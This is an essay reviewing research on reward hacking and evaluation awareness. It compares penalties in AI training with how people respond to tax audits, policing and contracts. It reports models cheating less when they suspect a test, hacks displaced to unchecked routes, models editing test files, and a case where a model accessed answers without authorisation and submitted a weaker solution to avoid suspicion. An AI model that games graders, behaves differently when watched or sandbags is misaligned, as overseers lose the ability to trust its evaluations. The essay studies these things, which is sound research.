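A small experiment with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a honeypot, a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line cut the rate only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice tested only one honeypot this way and calls the work tentative.

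Fable 5.2 also cheated far less than Claude Opus 5.5 on a wider set of honeypots, but seemed to lie, overclaim and exploit weak graders about as often. If that holds up, its low cheating rate on planted tests makes it look more honest than it is elsewhere.

Developers' reports show that awareness of being tested is common, but they give less information about its effects. Apollo Research found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1 percent of samples at one high setting for reasoning effort and in 50.6 percent at the maximum. OpenAI reports that Apollo had only three days for its tests and considered Astra's low rates of misbehaviour weak evidence either way. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because a model voiced such awareness so often.

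OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, with Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each taking the final turn. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 percent of cases, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. Astra had 53 percent fewer serious violations than Sol. The reduction was 57 percent when OpenAI excluded cases where either model had voiced awareness, so voiced awareness does not explain the improvement. Unvoiced awareness might still explain it, and Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5 model does not always voice such awareness.

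Anthropic examines models' internal activity for signs that they are aware of being tested but don't say so. For Mythos 5.2, its analysis linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says little about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

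For earlier models, Anthropic tested the effect by suppressing the internal signals associated with being tested. Hua recounts that this sometimes produced more misaligned responses from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 became modestly more willing to help with misuse and to follow an operator's harmful instructions, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. *Evaluation Awareness* summarises similar results for Mythos Preview, with little effect on deception or power-seeking.

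These experiments support a causal link, but the link may not be deterrence. Anthropic suggests that noticing a possible test may be part of how Opus 4.6 recognises a harmful request. If so, suppressing the signal would weaken the model's judgment, and the unsuppressed model might refuse just as often outside tests.

### What the tests leave open about training

A model that ignores a notice may still respond to a fine in training. Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in all 120 episodes, with or without the auditor, but a fine lowers the reward for cheating regardless of what the model expects. However, training would lack honest responses to reinforce. In GRPO, if all eight responses to a task cheat and receive the same fine, each one's reward equals the group average and the update changes nothing. Including the sentence about priorities in the prompt might solve this by leading the model to sample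 some honest responses, which training could then reinforce.

Training can also change how a model responds to being told about a check. If developers announced audits that never took place, cheating would still earn full reward when the notice was present, and the model could learn to ignore it. Burglars can similarly learn from experience that a patrol has gone. A finished model's response to a notice therefore depends partly on its training history, which outsiders rarely know. Readers cannot tell from the two Claude models' perfect record which checks, if any, produced it.

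A model's beliefs about its grader may already affect its behaviour during training. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that suppressing the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5 changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. They also cite earlier work in which training against misconduct generalised less well when the model was more aware of its graders. Correcting such a model might therefore teach it where a check applies but leave it just as likely to break the rule elsewhere.

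A test after training could help distinguish that outcome from a real change in the model's tendencies. Developers could penalise one hack in training, then truthfully tell some copies of the finished model that nobody checks for a second hack. If those copies used the second hack more often than copies that were not told, expectations about the check must have been limiting its use.

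## Which institutional findings carry over to AI training and which do not

No experiment has yet measured displacement in AI training directly, so judgments about which institutional findings carry over rest on partial evidence. A pattern can also carry over without its cause, and the cause determines when the pattern will hold. The table compares six findings by whether the pattern carries over and whether its cause does.

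| Finding | Why it happens among people | What training would need | Evidence from training | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations move to unverified items | The motive remains, and an unverified item serves it as well | An unchecked hack that the model already produces and that pays at least as well as honest work | Theory predicts it, but no controlled test exists | Likely in those conditions, unproven |
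| Crime moves less than fully | Other places are worse, and moving is risky | Alternatives that are rare or pay no better than honest work | Indirect | May carry over, for other reasons |
| Benefits spread to unchecked violations | Offenders overestimate the reach of enforcement, or go to jail | A penalty that weakens something the violations share | One direct comparison, plus experiments that rewarded good conduct | Carries over, with a different cause |
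| Certainty deters more than severity | Offenders may like risk or ignore small chances | Frequent fines that give steadier updates than rare ones | One experiment on a small model | Pattern carries over, explanation does not |
| Cases gather just below a threshold | People know the line and adjust their figures | Responses just inside the line that keep their full reward | A small excess that could be chance | Plausible, weak evidence |
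| People corrupt the measure | Those under pressure handle the records | A model that can alter the check or what it reads | Models edit test files | Carries over well |

### The patterns and their causes

The Ecuadorian firms that Carrillo and colleagues studied could offset a dollar of newly reported revenue with a dollar of unverifiable costs. Similarly, a model prevented from editing tests can hardcode answers instead. But an honest firm always pays more tax than one that cheats successfully, whereas a model that can solve the problem earns full reward for solving it. Displacement should therefore be greatest on tasks that the model cannot solve honestly. In the earlier three-response example, the displacement ratio was 0.29 when honest work earned as much as the unchecked violation and 0.89 when it earned 30 percent less. Researchers could test this by sorting tasks by how often the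 model solves them without cheating. The Ecuadorian ratio of up to 0.96 depends on tax rates and on how auditors choose firms, so it does not predict the ratio in training.

The policing trials also can't predict how much displacement to expect in AI training. Braga and colleagues' review found little displacement of crime, and Blattman and colleagues' estimate for Bogotá was too uncertain to settle the question. Drug dealers in Jersey City didn't move, partly because rivals controlled the other streets. A coding model has no rivals, so the dealers' behavior is no reason to expect little displacement in training. The difference between types of crime in Bogotá is more useful. Property crime seemed to move, but violent crime did not. A hack that passes the tests is more like theft than like an attack in anger, since every new task offers the reward again.

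Diffusion of benefits has appeared in training. When Khalifa and colleagues penalised cheating in an arithmetic game, the model also cheated less on programming problems, where no penalty had ever applied. This probably happened because the model uses the same parameters for both tasks, not because it misjudged how far the penalty reached. Such restraint does not depend on a mistake, so it could last longer than the human kind. It could still disappear if later training rewarded cheating where it is not checked.

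Wang and colleagues found that frequent mild audits improved responses more than rare severe ones, which is consistent with Becker's evidence that certainty of punishment deters felonies more than severity does. But the causes differ, and this changes the practical advice. Becker's explanation is that offenders have a taste for risk, whereas the rare fines in Wang and colleagues' study worked less well because they made the updates noisy. A larger fine might still deter a burglar, but it can leave a GRPO update unchanged.

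Spanish firms know where the six-million-euro threshold is, whereas the model that Wang and colleagues audited could have bunched without knowing about the margin. Højmark and colleagues cite a case closer to the human behaviour, from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos. A model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Ecuadorian firms seem to have kept their reported profit rates believable for a similar reason. The Mythos case is a single episode, so it shows that a model can anticipate suspicion in this way, but not how often models do so.

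Campbell's law, which predicts that people will corrupt a measure used to judge them, carries over best. Teachers in Chicago altered answer sheets they handled, much as models edit test files they can open. Developers can lock the files, which is easier than taking the answer sheets away from every teacher. The law also predicts damage to the activity being measured, and models trained on medical rubrics scored higher but made worse decisions by physicians' criteria.

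The claim that a measure does more damage the more it is used has only slight support in AI training. In an exploratory run, Wang and colleagues weakened the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which let the scoring model shape behaviour more strongly. Estimated true quality then fell by 0.067 standard deviations from its peak, compared with at most 0.007 in runs with stronger penalties.

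### How training differs from enforcement against people

A burglar already wants money when police patrols begin, whereas a model may have little tendency to cheat until training rewards cheating. A check added early in training might therefore prevent that tendency from forming, while police can only suppress a motive that already exists. In the experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues, models did worse on safety tests after they learned to hack rewards. If early checks do prevent the tendency, the displacement ratio will depend on when the check begins. Researchers could test this by adding the same penalty at the first step of one run and after several hundred steps of another, then comparing each run with an unpenalised copy.

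Unchecked conduct grows during training only if it helps the model earn reward, takes up probability that a penalty has freed from other conduct, or spreads along with something else that training strengthens. In Wang and colleagues' runs, agreement with users' wrong answers did none of these and stayed near its starting level, although neither scoring model penalised it.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives evidence that a behaviour's growth can be predicted without reference to motives. It uses an equation from population genetics, in which growth depends on how common the behaviour is at the start and how much more reward it earns than the alternatives. The Beam team fitted one constant on a single run and used it to forecast how much each component of the reward would rise in other runs. Across 318 runs, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. They covered only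 behaviour that the reward scored, so they provide little evidence about behaviour that merely spreads along with it.

Researchers could partly separate these causes by comparing how often the unchecked violation and honest work occur. In the three-response example with equal rewards, the fine raised the unchecked violation from 20 to 29 percent of responses, but its odds relative to honest work stayed at 2 to 5. When honest work earned less, the odds rose to 8 to 1, with or without the fine. In that formula, fining one response shifts probability to the others but never changes the odds between them. If two copies of a real model, one trained with the fine and one without, ended with different odds, the formula would be missing something. Shared parameters could explain the difference, as could stopping training before the odds had settled.

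#### Switching costs and sampling

A burglar can decide to try a skylight for the first time, but reinforcement learning only strengthens behavior the model has already produced. The difficulty a person faces in switching methods therefore corresponds, in training, to how rarely the model samples the alternative and succeeds with it.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) measured this with small models trained from scratch on puzzles. In one puzzle, a key opens a chest four times in five, but in some games the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After two or three failures with the key, the model should switch to the hammer. A coding model is in a similar position when a developer has just blocked a hack.

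The researchers varied how often the models had seen such switches before reinforcement learning began. When switches were rare, a model usually learned to switch for every rule or for none. In 138 of 210 runs, the model learned to switch for none of the nine rules tested, in 53 for all nine, and in only 19 for some.

The model tried each problem several times, and the group of attempts could teach it to switch only if at least one attempt switched and won. If a single attempt does so with probability $q$, the expected number of successful groups is

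$$M\left[1-(1-q)^N\right]$$

where $M$ is the number of groups in the run and $N$ the number of attempts in each. About 35 expected successful groups gave a run an even chance of learning the switch. With 10, the chance was about one in ten, and with 80 it was about nine in ten. One switch was so rare that no run learned it on the normal budget. With four to eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs did.

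If displacement works this way, an average ratio can be misleading. A ratio of 0.5 could mean that every run shifted halfway, or that half the runs shifted completely and the others did not shift. Many of the training experiments had only one run per condition, which is too few to distinguish these two cases.

Short runs could also miss displacement. Khalifa and colleagues' larger model changed the target number instead of the test roughly once every dozen steps. At that rate, it would need about 400 steps to produce 35 successful groups. This is only a rough guide, because the puzzle models had at most 85 million parameters and the threshold changed with the training recipe.

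A rare alternative can still spread widely once a run has learned it. In one run, the model never tried the hammer on a particular rule, yet its probability of switching to the hammer on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. A second hack could likewise spread to tasks on which the model had never sampled it. This spread depends on shared parameters. The simulation in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* had none, so a trait that no response showed could not spread.

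#### Penalties, records and populations

In Olken's Indonesian villages, the threat of an audit seems to have been enough to reduce theft. A training penalty works even on a model that cannot anticipate it, but only if the developer applies it. Agarwal and colleagues adapt Becker's theory to this difference by calling a behaviour "incentivized" only when the training signal makes it more probable, whether or not the model reasons about rewards. For a model without foresight, an audit has no effect unless it takes place, and announcing it makes no difference.

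Developers also have better records than police forces do. They can read every response, discard a run that goes wrong, and restart from the same saved model with a different penalty, whereas a city cannot repeat last year without its patrols. Wang and Huang point out that developers can also inspect the scoring model and often calculate how its score responds to each quality. Developers still need people to judge how much each quality should matter.

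Even complete records do not reveal every violation. Moya and colleagues proved that a training record can look the same whichever of two accepted groups of responses is wrong. A developer who doesn't recognise a hack can replay the run many times without finding it.

Police deal with a varied population, but a developer trains one model, so removing offenders has no direct counterpart in training. Such removal may explain part of the diffusion in Jersey City. The closest equivalent is returning to an earlier version of the model, which also erases any useful skills it has learned since. Training also has no counterpart to the recruitment of new offenders, as when a new dealer takes over from one in jail.

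Displacement is also more gradual in a varied population. After a patrol arrives, some burglars move and others give up. Copies of a trained model share the same tendencies, so if the model learns a second hack, that hack can appear wherever people use the model.

### Contracts and economic agents

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare a reward function with a contract. Contracts have gaps because people cannot foresee everything, drafting takes effort, and courts cannot verify some facts. Rewards have gaps for similar reasons: designers overlook side effects, engineering a reward takes effort, and known methods cannot train for some goals. They conclude that designers should treat a flawed reward as the normal case, as economists treat an incomplete contract.

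They acknowledge that the two cases seem to differ, since workers have interests of their own while designers choose an AI system's goal, so the system should not need persuading. They answer that a conflict of interest appears as soon as the stated reward differs from what people want. A system that pursues the stated reward will then work against its designers much as a self-interested worker would. This assumes that the system pursues its reward, which other researchers doubt.

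Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to weaken some incentives on purpose has been applied to AI training. The developer of a self-driving car might reward speed less than seems best, to protect cooperation with other drivers, which is harder to reward. The formula for the best-trained model gives this some support, because a stronger drift penalty weakens the reward's influence. In the example where honest work earned less, raising the weight of that penalty from 0.1 to 1 lowers the displacement ratio from 0.89 to 0.35. The drawback is slower progress on whatever the reward measures correctly.

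Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main argument concerns what contracts leave out. Someone hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in the way, even if the contract doesn't mention it. Law and custom supply the missing term, along with penalties such as a bill for the damage, a bad reputation or guilt. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no incentive to avoid the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield expect any robust solution to require AI systems to draw on such outside norms.

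Language models have since learned many of these norms from text, but Ozer and Nti's tests suggest that a model can learn a norm and still break it.

#### What the agency literature leaves out

Economists also study agency rents, which are the gains an agent can make at an employer's expense because the employer monitors it imperfectly. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Robin Hanson argued that the literature on agency failures does not fit Paul Christiano's fear that humans could lose control to influence-seeking AI systems. Stuart Armstrong objected in *And the AI would have got away with it too if* that Hanson's argument depends on institutions or rivals that can stop AI agents from abusing their power.

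Carlier and Davidson (2020) concluded in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* that the literature gives little evidence either way. Most of its models assume that the employer knows every action the agent could take. They searched extensively and found only two papers in which the employer was less rational than the agent. The results also depend heavily on each model's assumptions, so a finding about one relationship may not hold for another.

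Actions that nobody has anticipated are a serious problem for the theory of partial checks. The school in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example knows that it wants pupils to think for themselves and can try to estimate how much drilling reduces this, but nobody can estimate the harm of a hack that nobody has thought of. A commenter on Carlier and Davidson's article objected that real employers are often unaware of what their workers could do, so economists would probably have noticed if this made their models fail. That is reasonable where new workers behave much as earlier ones did, but less reassuring for an AI model whose next version may find hacks that the current one cannot.

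The assumption that contracts can be enforced is less of a problem in training. A court may fail to collect a fine from a worker, but a penalty in the reward takes effect whenever the check detects the violation. Armstrong's objection applies more to deployed AI agents, whose owners may detect abuse too late to stop it.

#### Laws and loopholes

In Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky warns that people obeying the law are poor analogies for mathematical algorithms. But he adds that people who expect no penalty for obeying only the letter of a law often show the same pattern, moving to a similar, barely legal strategy when a profitable one becomes illegal.

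Yudkowsky's main example is an AI system that plans to make people happy by giving them heroin. Its programmers penalise that, so it considers cocaine, then a new drug, then paying people to administer the heroin. He expects this pattern when a system searches for ways to reach a goal, the options are too many to list, and the goal does not fully capture what people value. Human loophole-seeking meets these conditions, but it only illustrates the argument. Whether the pattern appears in AI training depends on whether training also meets them.

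He suggests letting AI systems act only within approved categories, instead of allowing everything that isn't on a list of bans. Tax authorities do something similar when they accept a VAT deduction only if the seller has reported the sale, though this comes at some cost to honest buyers.

A commenter addressed as Paul doubted that anyone would build a system that maximises a goal and then patch it with penalties, because the design looks hopeless from the start. Developers do penalise particular hacks, as Khalifa and colleagues did. But their model had no fixed goal for the penalty to leave intact, and the penalty also changed the model's behaviour outside the penalised task. Paul's doubt therefore concerns how directly Yudkowsky's argument applies to today's training, and it does not rule out loophole-seeking.

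### Models that seek reward

How well deterrence theory fits depends partly on whether models come to pursue reward. Højmark and colleagues credit Turner (2022) with the point that a model can reliably earn reward without reasoning about it or even representing it. In this view, reward strengthens whatever thoughts and actions came before it. A robot that gets reward for putting rubbish in a bin may come to look for rubbish rather than for the button that delivers the reward. Training selects for behaviour that earns reward, but this doesn't guarantee that the model will have reward as its goal. Evolution, for example, selected people for passing on their genes, but most people mainly want other things.

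This argument is compatible with reward hacking. A model that hardcodes answers may have learned a habit that passes tests, without caring about the score. But language models are trained on text about rewards before reinforcement learning begins, so they can reason about the grader early in training, and this reasoning can become more common if it helps them score well. Other critics think the argument fails for more capable systems that plan ahead, which they expect to pursue reward more single-mindedly than people do.

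The evidence so far is mixed. Later versions of o3 responded more strongly to what they had learned about the grader, but the same test on Olmo 3 did not show this effect. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts and acted to satisfy it in 39 to 42 percent. These figures do not measure how common such behaviour is in ordinary use, and Højmark and colleagues expect it to vary by setting. For example, a model might follow rules of thumb in conversation but reason about graders in coding tasks that resemble its training.

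If models do come to seek reward, the comparison with people will fit better in several ways. A penalty would leave the motive intact, just as a fine doesn't remove a burglar's need for money. The model's expectations about checks would affect its behavior, so Lazear's choice between announced and secret checks would become relevant. A model that was unsure what a check covered might hold back from unchecked violations, then return to them once it learned they were unchecked, as offenders might after a police crackdown.

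Switching might also become easier, because a model that reasons about how to satisfy its grader can look for a second hack deliberately instead of producing one by chance. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the untrained model could already propose plans covering 54 percent of the known loopholes. The calculation by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues might then underestimate how quickly displacement appears, unless researchers measured $q$ after the model began to reason in this way.

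Other differences would remain. The developer would still train a single model, be able to restart from a saved version, and need enough successful responses to reinforce. But the developer's records would become harder to interpret, because a model that seeks reward and a model that aims to do the task behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Replaying such cases could not distinguish the two models, so developers would have to change what the model believes about the grader, as Højmark and colleagues did.

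The economic models assume a motive already exists, so they have no counterpart to the finding in *Physics of RL* that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

### Hypotheses and evidence

Findings about human institutions can suggest hypotheses about AI training, but they aren't evidence that those hypotheses are true. A well-designed study of tax evasion, for example, is strong evidence about taxpayers but not about models. Wang and colleagues took hypotheses about audits, and a method for measuring bunching, from economic research on people. Before each experiment, they specified which results would count for or against a hypothesis. They also state that their findings don't support causal claims about real economies or regulators.

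Economists have long suspected that regulators who come from an industry will favour it, though some expect such regulators to be better informed. Wang and colleagues treated a scoring model as the regulator and hypothesised that a model could exploit it more easily if both came from the same family. Their results did not support this. Scoring models did rate responses from their own family about 0.1 standard deviations too high, but after equal amounts of training, the share of the score gain that did not reflect better quality was almost the same for related and unrelated pairs (a difference of 0.002, with a 95 percent interval from −0.100 to 0.101).

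The amount of data used to train the scoring models mattered much more. When the researchers simply picked the highest-scoring of 64 responses, the unbacked share averaged 42 percent for scoring models trained on 5,000 pairs of responses and 17 percent for those trained on 80,000. A developer who relied on the analogy might have spent money on an unrelated scoring model when more training data would have helped more.

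*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that economists had already defined behaviours which AI researchers now call "covert subversion" and "deferred subversion". These shared definitions may lead researchers to useful theory, but they are not evidence that its results carry over to AI training, because each result still depends on its own assumptions.

Some mathematical results carry over because their assumptions hold in both settings. The Price equation applies to both birds and language models because it assumes no motives, beliefs or costs. Holmstrom and Milgrom's result assumes more, including that an agent divides effort between competing tasks. Developers can check that assumption in their own models by rewarding one quality more strongly and measuring whether the others decline.

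The measured size of an effect carries over least well. The ratio of about 0.25 for money that moved from tax havens into British property depended on property prices, banking rules and what else the owners could buy, and a coding task has no equivalent of these factors. A developer who needs a number has to measure it in training runs, using several copies in each condition and counting the hacks that the penalty does not cover.
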